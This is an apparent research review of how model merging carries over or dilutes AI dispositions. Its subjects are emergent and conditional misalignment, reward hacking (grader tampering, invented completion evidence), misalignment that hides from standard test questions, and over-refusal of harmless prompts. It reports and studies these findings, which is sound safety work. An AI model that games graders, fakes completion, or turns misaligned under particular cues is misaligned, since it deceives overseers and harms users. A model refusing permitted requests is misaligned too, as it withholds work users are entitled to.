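In most of these cases the parent models were closely related, such as neighbouring checkpoints or runs on the same data. The Accio Team deliberately made its two parents different. It started both from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a finished assistant. It trained the Marathon Expert on long tasks, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning, and the Sprint Expert on a broader range of shorter tasks with SFT alone. The team then averaged the two equally and trained the merged model with reinforcement learning on office tasks.

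The parents differed in more than skill. The Marathon Expert's reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing quickly. Among attempts at a task that were equally accurate, an attempt with S steps received an efficiency reward of

(S̄ − S) / S̄,

where S̄ is the average number of steps. If the average is 10, an attempt with 8 steps earns +0.2 and one with 12 earns −0.2. This saves time and money, but checking a file a second time also takes a step, and so may asking the user for confirmation. The Sprint Expert had no such reward. How much of the Marathon Expert's haste, if it had any, ended up in the merged model is unknown, and it need not be half.

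The published data would not settle this. The Accio Team describes its SFT data in some detail, with about 15,000 examples in four categories, but it gives only combined totals for the two experts, so a reader can't tell which expert was trained on which examples. Nearly half of the examples are in a category partly meant to teach the model to follow the policies it is given, and it would be useful to know whether both experts were trained on it.

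The team compared the soup with its two parents only on ability. On WildClawBench, a set of open-ended tasks, the Marathon Expert scored 50.8, the Sprint Expert 45.3 and the soup 48.3, almost exactly halfway between them. On AutomationBench, which tests work across several applications, the soup beat both parents. On Claw-Eval, it did slightly worse than the better parent. The team also tried SLERP, which did about as well on Claw-Eval but worse on a tool-use test, and dropped it. The team calls merging a "capability-balancing step", which fits these results.

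On Claw-Eval, the finished Occamy-1.0 made 15% fewer tool calls and produced 20% fewer tokens than the Qwen model it started from, although it took almost as many turns. The merge could have preserved the Marathon Expert's efficient habits, but the difference could equally come from the later reinforcement learning or from making fewer mistakes. The same counts for both experts and the soup would help narrow down the cause.

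The Accio Team also measured reward hacking, a habit that matters more for safety. It checked 4,352 recorded attempts for behavior such as tampering with the grading or inventing evidence that a task was complete, and confirmed four cases, all from repeated attempts at one task. A similar check could be run on the parents and the soup, but at a rate of about one in a thousand, reliably detecting a doubling would take roughly 25,000 attempts per model. Using tasks that are known to be easy to cheat on would be more practical.

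### Reporting a candidate that was not used

Developers seldom publish much about the versions they rejected, though these show what a developer was choosing between. Engineering Group summarized its unsuccessful soups in one sentence, the Accio Team mentioned one alternative, and Ai2 reported only the best Tülu 3 soup at each size.

Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, document a rejected candidate more openly, although it was a stretch of training and not a merge. The report describes Soofi S, a model with about 30 billion parameters from a German consortium. Near the end of pretraining, the team ran one more stage of about 0.3 trillion tokens in which the learning rate fell to zero. They saw no clear improvement on benchmarks and discarded the resulting checkpoints. The report's main table of training stages still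 includes this one, with its length, learning rates and a note that it was not used.

A reader therefore knows that there was another version and why it was rejected, but not how it would have behaved, because the decision was based on benchmarks. Outsiders could test the discarded version only if it were public. Droste and colleagues plan to release selected intermediate checkpoints. Releasing selected merges would also make sense, since a developer who tries twenty soups has already scored all twenty.

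Droste and colleagues also report that outsiders who examined one of the training datasets after its release found reworded questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The developers had tracked the model's GPQA score throughout this part of training, but its gradual rise from 32.3 to 43.4 looked like ordinary progress because the score on a programming test rose by 18 points over the same period. The questions were included by mistake because GPQA's only set of questions is labelled "train", and the software that assembled the dataset treated it as training data.

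A wider check found the same fault with three other tests, including TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A high TruthfulQA score for Soofi S would therefore be poor evidence that the model is truthful. Outsiders could find the problem because they had the data. To look for an unnoticed influence from a merge in the same way, they would need the parent models, which Engineering Group, the Accio Team and the makers of Limite 1B do not list among their releases.

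## Merging models that became misaligned without being trained to be

Developers report little about what merging does to dispositions, so most of the evidence comes from merges that researchers made for study. Dispositions that nobody trained for are the hardest to look for. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful data.

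Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of its answers to a wider set of 48. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the same effect after reinforcement learning and in models without safety training.

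Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that popular merging methods transfer misalignment from expert models along with their expertise. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, separately measured merging's effects on the behaviour a model was trained for and the behaviour that came with it.

### How the experiment works

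Zhou and Rodolà used four publicly released checkpoints that other researchers had made misaligned on purpose. Two were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and two were versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In each pair, one had learned to give bad medical advice and the other to give risky financial advice.

Each checkpoint is a LoRA adapter, like those that SafeMERGE combines, on top of a model whose weights stay frozen. A merge is a weighted average of two adapters' weight changes. λ is the second adapter's share, so λ = 0 is the original misaligned checkpoint. When Zhou and Rodolà used the second adapter to dilute the first, they rescaled it in each part of the network to match the first one's size. Otherwise, a merge at λ = 0.3 would dilute the first adapter mildly if the second were small and severely if it were large.

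They measured broad misalignment with eight general questions, such as what to do when bored or how to make a quick buck. For the narrow behaviour, they used the same eight questions moved to a medical or financial setting. A language model judged every answer, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The main result is retention, the share of a behaviour that survives the merge:

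retention = (merged model's score − floor) / (original checkpoint's score − floor),

where the floor is the score of the model without any adapter. For misalignment the floor was zero.

### Two misaligned parents

Zhou and Rodolà first merged the medical checkpoint with the financial one. They then merged a misaligned checkpoint with an adapter trained on an unrelated, harmless task. The table gives the percentage of broad misalignment that remained.

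| λ | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89 | 78 | 92 | 77 |
| 0.2 | 91 | 62 | 86 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 83 | 37 | 88 | 19 |
| 0.4 | 96 | 10 | 83 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 1 | 92 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 0 | 91 | 0 |

Merging two misaligned models preserved between 83% and 96% of the misalignment at every λ, while an equal mix of a misaligned model and a benign one preserved almost none.

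The two kinds of column seem to use different baselines. Zhou and Rodolà compare the score of a merge of two misaligned parents with the weighted mean of the parents' scores, but the figures for merges with a benign partner appear to be percentages of the undiluted checkpoint's score. Measured against the weighted mean, the benign figures for Qwen would be 87% at λ = 0.1, 53% at 0.3 and 2% at 0.5. So the choice of partner has little effect in a 10% mixture but a very large effect in an equal one.

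Misaligned models seem to reinforce each other when merged because they become misaligned in similar ways. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that different misaligned fine-tunes of one model develop similar internal representations of misalignment (*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Nadaf compared three released adapters for Qwen2.5-14B, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The adapters shifted the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, versus 0.11 for random adapters. Averaging such adapters keeps the part they share at full strength.

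This result is probably the most relevant to soups like those of Ai2 and Meta. Averaging is unlikely to remove an unwanted trait that every run has learned, as with a bias that several reward models share.

### One misaligned parent

When only one parent was misaligned, the broad behaviour faded before the narrow one. For Qwen's medical checkpoint at λ = 0.4, 10% of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37% of the harmful answers to medical questions.

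Zhou and Rodolà tested four checkpoints at seven values of λ. The narrow behaviour survived significantly better than the broad behaviour in 22 of the 28 cases, and the reverse never happened. The other six cases were mostly at λ = 0.1, where little had changed yet, or at high λ, where both behaviours had nearly disappeared. Two other benign adapters, one for mathematics and one for retrieving information, gave a similar result on Llama. Diluting with random numbers also preserved the narrow behaviour better, though for Qwen's financial checkpoint the gap was one percentage point (87% against 88%).

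The merging rule affects how much misalignment remains. For Qwen at λ = 0.1, plain averaging kept 85% of the broad misalignment and TIES kept 48%. In these tests, DARE kept about as much as plain averaging, and sometimes more, although Song and Zheng suggest that it can reduce the spread of misaligned behaviour. TIES also removed more of the narrow behaviour, so it does not selectively remove misalignment.

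### Why a merged model can look safer than it is

If a developer merges an adapter of doubtful origin with harmless ones, the broad misalignment that would have been the warning sign disappears before the harmful answers on medical topics do. At λ = 0.4, the merged model could still give more than a third of the original's harmful medical answers. It would seem safe to a developer who asked only the usual general questions, because few of those answers would be misaligned.

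The remaining behaviour may also be worse than bad medical advice. The "narrow" questions are general questions with a hospital or a doctor added, such as how a doctor can make a quick buck, rather than typical requests for medical advice. This closely resembles how Dubiński and colleagues test for conditional misalignment, which is broad misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the harmful training data. Some of what Zhou and Rodolà count as narrow behaviour could be broad misalignment that now needs a medical cue.

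Dubiński and colleagues found this pattern after mixing training data, without merging any models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on blends of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when they asked it to format its answers as Python code, 25% were misaligned, and with only 20% insecure code in the blend, 22% still were.

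To catch this in a merged model, a tester would need to ask questions that resemble each parent's training data. Someone who doesn't know what the parents were trained on can't do that systematically.

Merging can also remove the problem. When Zhou and Rodolà merged in a strongly aligned retrieval adapter without rescaling it, a share of just 10% eliminated both the broad and the narrow behaviour. In that case, testing with the general questions would have correctly shown that the problem was gone.

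### An ability that no merge could recreate

The third result concerns a useful ability instead of a harmful one. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they call activation oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In one test, the oracle has to identify a secret word from the activations of a model fine-tuned to hint at the word without saying it. None of the oracles were trained for this task.

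Zhou and Rodolà merged two released oracles. One had learned to classify activations, for example by whether the text that produced them was positive or negative. The other had learned to answer questions about a model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation starts. A third oracle had been trained on both tasks together.

On Qwen3-8B, the jointly trained oracle found the secret word 23.7% of the time. Neither parent scored above 9.5%, so even the sum of their scores would be lower. Zhou and Rodolà's many merges, including plain averages at various coefficients and TIES, scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's performance on classification, a trained task, but only 53% of its performance on finding secret words.

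Writing ΔW for an oracle's weight changes, they then calculated how close any weighted sum of the parents could come to the joint oracle by choosing α and β to minimize

‖ΔW_joint − αΔW₁ − βΔW₂‖².

With the best α and β, the merge reproduced 37% of the joint oracle's weight change on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Google's Gemma-2-9B, measured by squared size. Choosing a separate α and β for each part of the network raised these figures only to 40% and 33%. A weighted merge therefore could not reproduce most of the weight change from joint training, whatever the coefficients.

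Zhou and Rodolà also added the missing part back gradually. The score rose from 9.7% to 23.7% in nearly a straight line, with no sudden threshold. The endpoint was guaranteed, because adding back all of the missing part gives the joint oracle again. The missing part scored zero when used alone.

It is harder to say how much of the missing 63% matters, because part of it may be variation that would also appear between two joint training runs with different seeds. Repeating the calculation with several joint oracles would help separate that variation from the rest of the gap.

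### Merging compared with training on the pooled data

These results mean that someone who has both parents' datasets can't reproduce a merged model by training one model on all the data. The jointly trained model may be able to do things that no merge of the parents can.

How much this matters depends on the task. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, the best merge that kept general accuracy and was not tuned on the test questions retained 64% of the gains of four specialist models. Joint training did 56 points better, because a jointly trained model can benefit from every specialist's data. But in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026), merging two specialists trained on easier and harder tasks from one benchmark for software agents matched joint training on both. The two specialists' weight changes were nearly at right angles to each other, as were those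 of the two oracles, so this geometry alone does not predict whether a merge will fall short.

The closest comparison for emergent misalignment comes from Nadaf, who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on four kinds of harmful data, separately and together, then merged the four separate adapters. On a logarithmic scale, the probability of certain misaligned answers rose by 115.6 with the merge and by 128.2 with joint training on the same total amount of data.

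When Nadaf describes the merge as losing most of the effect, the comparison is with the sum of the four adapters' effects. One kind of harmful data alone gave an increase of about 118, judging by a threshold Nadaf calculated from that increase, so the merge was about as misaligned as a typical parent. This agrees with Zhou and Rodolà's first result.

The gap between merging and joint training is less certain. Training on four kinds of harmless data raised the same measure by 115.2, so most of the increase is unrelated to misalignment. When Nadaf also accounted for how probable the aligned answers had become, the merged model scored as more misaligned than the jointly trained one.

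Harmless data may also suppress misalignment more easily than a harmless adapter does. Dubiński and colleagues saw almost no misalignment on the standard questions when 10% of the training data was ordinary, whereas Zhou and Rodolà's merges with 10% of a benign adapter kept more than three quarters of the misalignment. The two studies used different models and different harmful data, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is another reason not to treat a merge coefficient as a share of the data.

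### Is this only linearity?

A sceptic could say these results are obvious because averaging preserves traits that both parent models have, weakens traits that only one has, and can't add traits that neither has.

One of Zhou and Rodolà's two replies is that the oracle's ability was strong in the joint model but weak in both parents. This is a real finding about joint training, but it is limited evidence about averaging, because a weighted sum of two weight changes always stays in the space they span. Joint training ended up surprisingly far outside that space.

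Their other reply is that the broad and narrow behaviours fade at different speeds, even though averaging shrinks a parent's whole weight change by the same factor. The linearity of averaging doesn't predict this difference, because behaviour is not linear in the weights. If it were, an equal merge with a benign partner would have left half of the misalignment instead of 1%.

However, a simple nonlinear rule explains much of the pattern. Suppose, as before, that merging averages log-odds. If one checkpoint gives misaligned answers 30% of the time and its benign partner does so 0.1% of the time, an equal merge gives them 2% of the time, which is 7% of the first checkpoint's rate. If both checkpoints gave misaligned answers 30% of the time, the merged model would too.

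The same rule can make the two behaviours fade at different speeds. Suppose, using invented rates, that the misaligned checkpoint gives misaligned answers to 30% of general questions and 80% of medical ones, and the benign partner does so for 0.1% of each. At λ = 0.2, the merge keeps 38% of the original rate for the broad behaviour and 54% for the narrow one, only because the narrow one started higher. The rule does not produce a gap as large as the one measured at λ = 0.4. Still, some of the measured difference may come from the starting rates and not from how the model stores the two behaviours. Zhou and Rodolà found that changing the judge's cut-off scores never reversed the order, but this does not equalize the starting rates.

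Zhou and Rodolà propose that the narrow behaviour is stored more redundantly than the broad one. When they kept a random 60% of the individual weight changes in the Qwen adapters and deleted the rest, about 30% of the narrow behaviour survived but no more than about 10% of the broad one. When they kept a random 25%, both disappeared. Keeping the *largest* 25% preserved 74% of the broad behaviour and 86% of the narrow one, which they take as evidence that both behaviours depend on the large changes.

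The total strength of the change may matter instead. DARE also deletes changes at random, but it scales up the ones that remain, and it was one of the least harmful merging rules. That would be surprising if random deletion were harmful in itself.

Another possible explanation is that the broad misalignment fades first because the model learned it last. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, and that stopping training early usually avoids the misalignment with little loss of task performance. Diluting an adapter makes its weight change smaller, which may resemble going back to an earlier point in training. Zhou and Rodolà also found that the broad misalignment faded first when they scaled an adapter down without merging it with anything, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

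### Adapters, test models and judges

Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters. Developers such as Meta and Ai2 average full sets of weights, which Zhou and Rodolà leave to future work. The difference could matter because the training method affects whether emergent misalignment appears at all. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with an adapter and with full fine-tuning. The adapter produced misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment, in about 19% of answers, so Zhou and Rodolà's experiments could be repeated with full weights.

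The closest full-weight evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who found that toxicity scores dropped when they averaged assistants with their base models. But those assistants were safety-trained to avoid toxicity, so the study does not show how averaging would affect a disposition that training did not target.

The test models are also extreme, since their makers trained them only on harmful advice. A developer's parent models would normally differ in milder ways, such as how readily they refuse. The misalignment experiments cover only two model families, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that it varies a great deal from one question to another, and eight questions are a small sample of a broad disposition. Zhou and Rodolà wrote the financial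 questions themselves and advise readers to treat the medical results as the main evidence.

The judge seems reasonably reliable. A second language model agreed well with it on whether answers were misaligned (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), as did one human on 62 answers (0.80). The exact percentages are less reliable. At λ = 0.25, a plain average with a benign adapter on Qwen kept 51% of the broad misalignment in the main experiment but 36% in the comparison of merging rules, which used about a third as many answers per merge. That is a large difference if both experiments used the same checkpoint.

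Retention also doesn't show whether the kind of misalignment has changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight types of misaligned behaviour in models trained on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates can behave very differently. A merged model that keeps 95% of the overall rate might therefore lie more often than its parents and give dangerous advice less often.

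Superficial features of the data are another concern. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that limited retraining seemed to cure misalignment quickly, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Merging in a benign adapter could likewise change the length or style of a model's answers. Comparing answers of similar length from the merged model and its misaligned parent would show whether the drop in broad misalignment remains.

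## Merging models trained for different values or personalities

Some researchers use merging to set a model's dispositions. They train one model for each value or personality trait, then use merge coefficients to set the balance between them. The parent models and their training data stay the same, so these experiments show how far changing the coefficients alone can move a disposition. None of the merged models was a released product.

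### Rewarded soups

A developer who uses reinforcement learning usually has to settle the balance between goals in advance. For example, the developer might score each answer with a helpfulness reward model and a harmlessness reward model, and give the two scores 70% and 30% of the weight. Trying 60% and 40% means training again. In *Rewarded soups*, Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to choose the balance after training:

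1. Make a copy of one starting model for each reward.
2. Train each copy with reinforcement learning on its own reward only.
3. Average the copies' weights, trying many sets of coefficients.
4. Keep the set whose merged model best fits the user's preference on held-out examples.

One test merged two versions of LLaMA-7B, an early model from Meta, that were trained to summarize news. One was trained with a reward model that scored completeness, and the other with one that scored factual accuracy. As the merge gave more weight to one version, the score that version was trained on gradually rose and the other fell. The merged models scored higher than the weighted mean of the two original models' scores.

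The researchers also trained models directly on mixtures of the two rewards, in several proportions, and measured how far each method's trade-offs fell short of an ideal point. Lower scores are better. The soups scored 0.367 against the mixed-reward models' 0.340 for news, and 1.176 against 1.186 for summaries of Reddit posts. Neither method was consistently better, but the soups needed only two training runs, while each new mixture of rewards needs its own.

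These scores came from the same reward models used to train the parent models. The two scores trade off smoothly, but this doesn't show that a reader would find the summaries more complete or more accurate.

Another test involved something closer to temperament. The researchers trained two copies of a simulated humanoid to walk, rewarding one for speed alone and the other for speed minus a penalty for forceful movements. Averages of these "risky" and "cautious" walkers balanced the two goals well, although a walker trained with half the penalty did slightly better.

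Ramé and colleagues argue that choosing the balance between rewards after training is more transparent than fixing it beforehand, because the choice becomes an explicit number. But if a developer releases one merged model without its coefficients, outsiders know no more about the balance than if the developer had mixed the rewards before training.

### When merging matches training on the mixed reward

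The two methods should give similar results if the parents share a pretrained starting point and stay close to it. Ramé and colleagues prove that the results approximately match in a simplified case where each reward falls with the square of the distance from the weights that maximize it.

An even simpler version shows what the coefficient means. Suppose two rewards have their best weights at θ₁ and θ₂ and fall off equally in all directions, at rates η₁ and η₂. If a user gives the second reward a share μ of the importance, the best model is (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, where

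λ = μη₂ / ((1 − μ)η₁ + μη₂).

A merge can therefore be exactly as good as training on the mixed reward, but the merging coefficient λ equals the reward weight μ only if the two rewards fall off at the same rate. If the second reward falls off four times as fast, a user who cares about both equally needs λ = 0.8. So a coefficient of 0.8 on a harmlessness model would not prove that the developer valued harmlessness more than helpfulness.

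In real networks, rewards fall off at different rates in different directions, so the best weights usually lie somewhat off the line between the parents. This can matter little in practice, as when the researchers trained image-captioning models on two rewards and setting λ equal to μ came close to the best result.

The guarantee also covers only users whose preference is a weighted sum of the rewards. If a user cares about something none of the rewards measures, no merging coefficient is certain to provide it. In the captioning tests, though, the merged models often scored better than both parent models on other measures too.

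### Personalized soups

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to individual users' preferences. They used three pairs of opposite preferences: answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, concise or thorough answers, and a friendly or an unfriendly tone. They trained a version of Tulu-7B, an early relative of Tülu 3, for each of the six preferences. GPT-4 supplied the training labels by choosing which of two answers fitted the preference better. A user picks one preference from each pair, and the merged model is the average of the three corresponding versions.

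The main competitor was a single model trained on all eight combinations at once, with the chosen preferences written into the prompt. The researchers compared six methods, using 50 questions for each combination. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, leaving out ties.

| Judge | Soup, average over all opponents | Jointly trained model, average over all opponents | Soup against jointly trained model |
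|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.2 | 52.5 | 53.0 |
| People | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.8 |

GPT-4 ranked the soup first, but the 24 human judges ranked the jointly trained model first, so a model's rankings are a poor substitute for people's when the methods are this close. GPT-4 might favour answers that follow its own labels, but both methods learned from those labels, so this does not obviously explain the difference.

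Merging had a clearer advantage in requiring less training. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic tones, they had to train only two more models for the soups, but had to retrain the joint model on 16 combinations. With GPT-4 as the judge, the soups then won 59% of their comparisons with the joint model.

The experiment shows that merging can combine preferences about different aspects of an answer. It gives little evidence about what happens when the parent models' values conflict directly, because none of the soups combined two opposites, such as the friendly and unfriendly versions.

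### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, tested goals that do conflict. They divided ten preference datasets into five groups, labelled for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, or one of two combinations of these. They used DPO to train a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each group, then merged the five resulting models using each of twelve existing methods and a new one. For comparison, they trained single models on all the data, mixed in three ways. They repeated everything with Mistral-7B-Instruct.

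The honesty test measures how well a model avoids making things up. The harmlessness score is the average of two tests. SALAD-Bench checks whether a model responds safely to harmful requests, and OR-Bench checks whether it still answers harmless requests that sound harmful. Improving on one can lower the score on the other. Higher scores are better on all of them.

| Model | Llama: honesty | Llama: harmful requests | Llama: harmless requests | Mistral: honesty | Mistral: harmful requests | Mistral: harmless requests |
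|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Trained for honesty | 54.7 | 92.2 | 22.0 | 65.2 | 84.0 | 60.8 |
| Trained for harmlessness | 53.3 | 92.4 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 85.4 | 69.5 |
| Best data mix | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Plain average of the five | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 60.6 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| New merging method (RESM) | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

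Yang and colleagues conclude that honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other. This is clearest for Mistral, where harmlessness training lowered the honesty score by three points and honesty training lowered the harmlessness average by four. But honesty training made Mistral safer on harmful requests, and the average fell only because the model also became much more reluctant to answer harmless ones. For Llama, harmlessness training hardly changed honesty.

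The researchers also average the percentage gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness over the original model. By this measure, the best data mix gained 10.2% on Llama and 1.5% on Mistral, while merging by plain averaging gained 7.4% on Llama and almost nothing on Mistral. Only two of the thirteen merging methods beat the best data mix by more than a tenth of a point on both models. One of them, RESM, gained 15.0% on Llama and 3.4% on Mistral.

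RESM splits each parent model's weight changes in each layer into directions and discards the weaker ones. It then adjusts the remaining directions so that those from different parents overlap less, and gives more influence to parents with a greater number of unusually large changes. The evidence favours some elaborate merging methods over mixing data, but it does not favour merging in general.

The combined figure also makes it hard to see what changed. Most of RESM's gain on Llama comes from the harmlessness average, which rose only because the merged model answered more harmless requests. On harmful requests, it did slightly worse than the original. Many developers would accept this trade because the original refused harmless requests so often, but calling the merged model "more harmless" would be misleading.

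### Personality vectors

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, isolated the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They used a public dataset with 10,000 dialogues for a high level of each trait and 10,000 for a low level. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on each of the ten sets, then subtracted the original weights from each result to get a task vector. They multiplied each vector by a scaling coefficient α and added it to the original model, so α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model.

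Each model answered a 44-item personality questionnaire in an interview, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the effect of adding or subtracting each vector at full strength.

| Trait | Original | High-trait vector added | Low-trait vector added | High-trait vector subtracted | Low-trait vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
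| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.02 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Scaling a single vector gave fine control over the ratings, which rose or fell steadily with α (correlation above 0.9). Agreeableness ratings ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, nearly the whole scale. The effect kept growing beyond α = 1. With the low-agreeableness vector at double strength, the model's output to the reader included "you're just a pawn in my game". The model's score on an instruction-following test stayed about the same.

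Subtraction worked less well. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a low-trait vector raises the trait, but in their table it lowered the rating for all five traits. This is probably because the ten vectors, even those for opposite traits, have a lot in common. They all make the model chat like a person, and subtracting one removes some of that effect. The models began to answer that, as AIs, they have no feelings, which probably led to low ratings on every trait.

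Combining all five traits in one model also weakened control. The average correlation between coefficient and rating fell to 0.58, or 0.65 when the researchers used DARE to thin out the vectors first. Describing the desired personality in the prompt gave a correlation of 0.83.

The vectors transferred to other models. Adding the high-extraversion vector raised the rating of a Korean-language model from 3.15 to 4.44, and that of a model playing Beethoven from 2.4 to 3.9. The low-extraversion vector lowered the Korean model's rating only from 3.15 to 3.00. But these models and the vectors were all derived from the same Llama model, and the researchers had to train new vectors for Qwen2.5-7B. In the Korean and Beethoven tests, they also added the personality vector at 1.4 times its normal strength and reduced the other model's own changes to 60%, so it is unclear how well the vectors transfer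 at normal strength.

GPT-4o's ratings seem sound, since they correlated at 0.92 with human ratings on a sample of 400 answers. It is less clear how well they reflect the models' behaviour. The interview prompt told the model to imagine being a real person, and a model can describe itself as agreeable without flattering its users. The researchers did not test, for example, whether a more agreeable model was more likely to agree with false claims. They did analyse the words the models used in 300-word introductions of themselves, but with all five traits merged, the correlation between coefficient and word use was only 0.18, or 0.30 with DARE.

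### Teaching refusals separately and merging them in

In *Merge to Learn*, Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024) measured refusals more directly. They trained an assistant from Llama 2 7B on 275,000 general examples, after removing as many refusals as they could find. They then tried to teach it to refuse harmful requests, using about 66,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They also added science and coding skills, and compared three ways of doing all this:

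- continuing to fine-tune the assistant on the new data
- retraining from the base model on the old and new data together
- fine-tuning the base model on each new dataset alone, then adding a fraction ω of each resulting task vector to the assistant

They set ω to the size of the new dataset divided by the size of the general one, which is 0.24 for the safety vector. The table shows the results of adding all three skills. "Safety" averages three tests of toxicity and harmful requests, and "harmless prompts" is the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model answered.

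| Model | General ability | Safety | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 49.9 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Continued fine-tuning | 40.3 | 99.8 | 16.0 |
| Retraining | 50.1 | 95.0 | 37.2 |
| Merging | 51.1 | 84.0 | 93.2 |

The same safety examples produced one model that refuses most harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts and another that answers nearly all of them. Someone who read the examples could predict that the models would refuse more than before, but not how far the refusals would extend to harmless prompts.

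Some of merging's advantage may come from a lower dose of safety training, since its safety score is also lower. Morrison and colleagues partly addressed this by trying five amounts of safety data for retraining and five values of ω for merging, then picking the model with the best balance for each method. Retraining raised safety by 87% but cut answers to harmless prompts by 40%, while merging raised safety by 73% and cut those answers by only 6%.

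A better dataset might also narrow the gap. Every safety example ended in a refusal, so the data included no helpful answers to harmless prompts that only sound dangerous. Adding some would probably help retraining more than merging, because merging had less of a problem to begin with.

The merging formula also mattered. When the researchers averaged the task vectors of the safety model and the assistant, increasing the weight on the safety vector reduced the weight on the assistant's. General ability and answers to harmless prompts then fell much further than when they added the safety vector without scaling down the assistant's.

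### Does one unsafe parent make the merge unsafe?

A developer can also change a model's values by accident, by merging in an expert chosen for its skill. In a paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues showed that misalignment can spread this way. They blame merging methods that ignore safety. Their remedy is to generate safety questions and questions from the expert's field, then use a merging method that chooses its coefficients by performance on such data. This treats safety as one of the skills the merge has to preserve. The safety questions therefore influence the final model even though they are not in any parent's training data.

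Later results suggest the subtitle is too strong as a general rule. Zhou and Rodolà found that an equal merge with a benign model removed almost all of the broad misalignment. But Hu and colleagues found that mixing just 10% of a base model into an assistant removed most or all of its advantage on a toxicity test. Both results make sense if averaging dilutes whatever only one parent has learned, whether that is giving harmful advice or refusing to give it. The same dilution can undo some of the damage that fine-tuning does to refusals, as in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*.

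If dilution is the problem, adding task vectors without shrinking the safety vector should cause less damage. Morrison and colleagues' results fit this. Their assistant scored 89.3 on safety with only the safety vector added. Adding the science expert's vector left the score at 89.1, and adding the coding expert's vector instead lowered it to 85.0. Neither expert had any safety training. If an expert had learned harmful behaviour, adding its vector would add that behaviour along with the skill, so these results don't show that the method is safe for such experts.

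### How often does a merged model fall between its parents?

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* reports three scores relevant to values for thirteen merges each of Mistral and Llama models: honesty, safety on harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones. In a rough count, all 39 Mistral scores fell within the range of the five parent models' scores, while 15 of the 39 Llama scores fell outside their parents' range.

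Eight of those 15 were honesty scores. The parents' honesty scores spanned less than three points, so some of these results may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the four merges that scored above the parents on harmless requests, since they scored between 63 and 70 and the parents scored between 22 and 59. All four used methods that delete or reshape parts of the parents' weight changes.

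Plain averaging was much more predictable, with scores within 3.5 points of the parents' mean on all three measures for both models. This suggests that the parents' scores may help predict how an averaged model behaves. However, these parents were all short DPO runs from the same assistant, and parents that differ more could give less predictable results.

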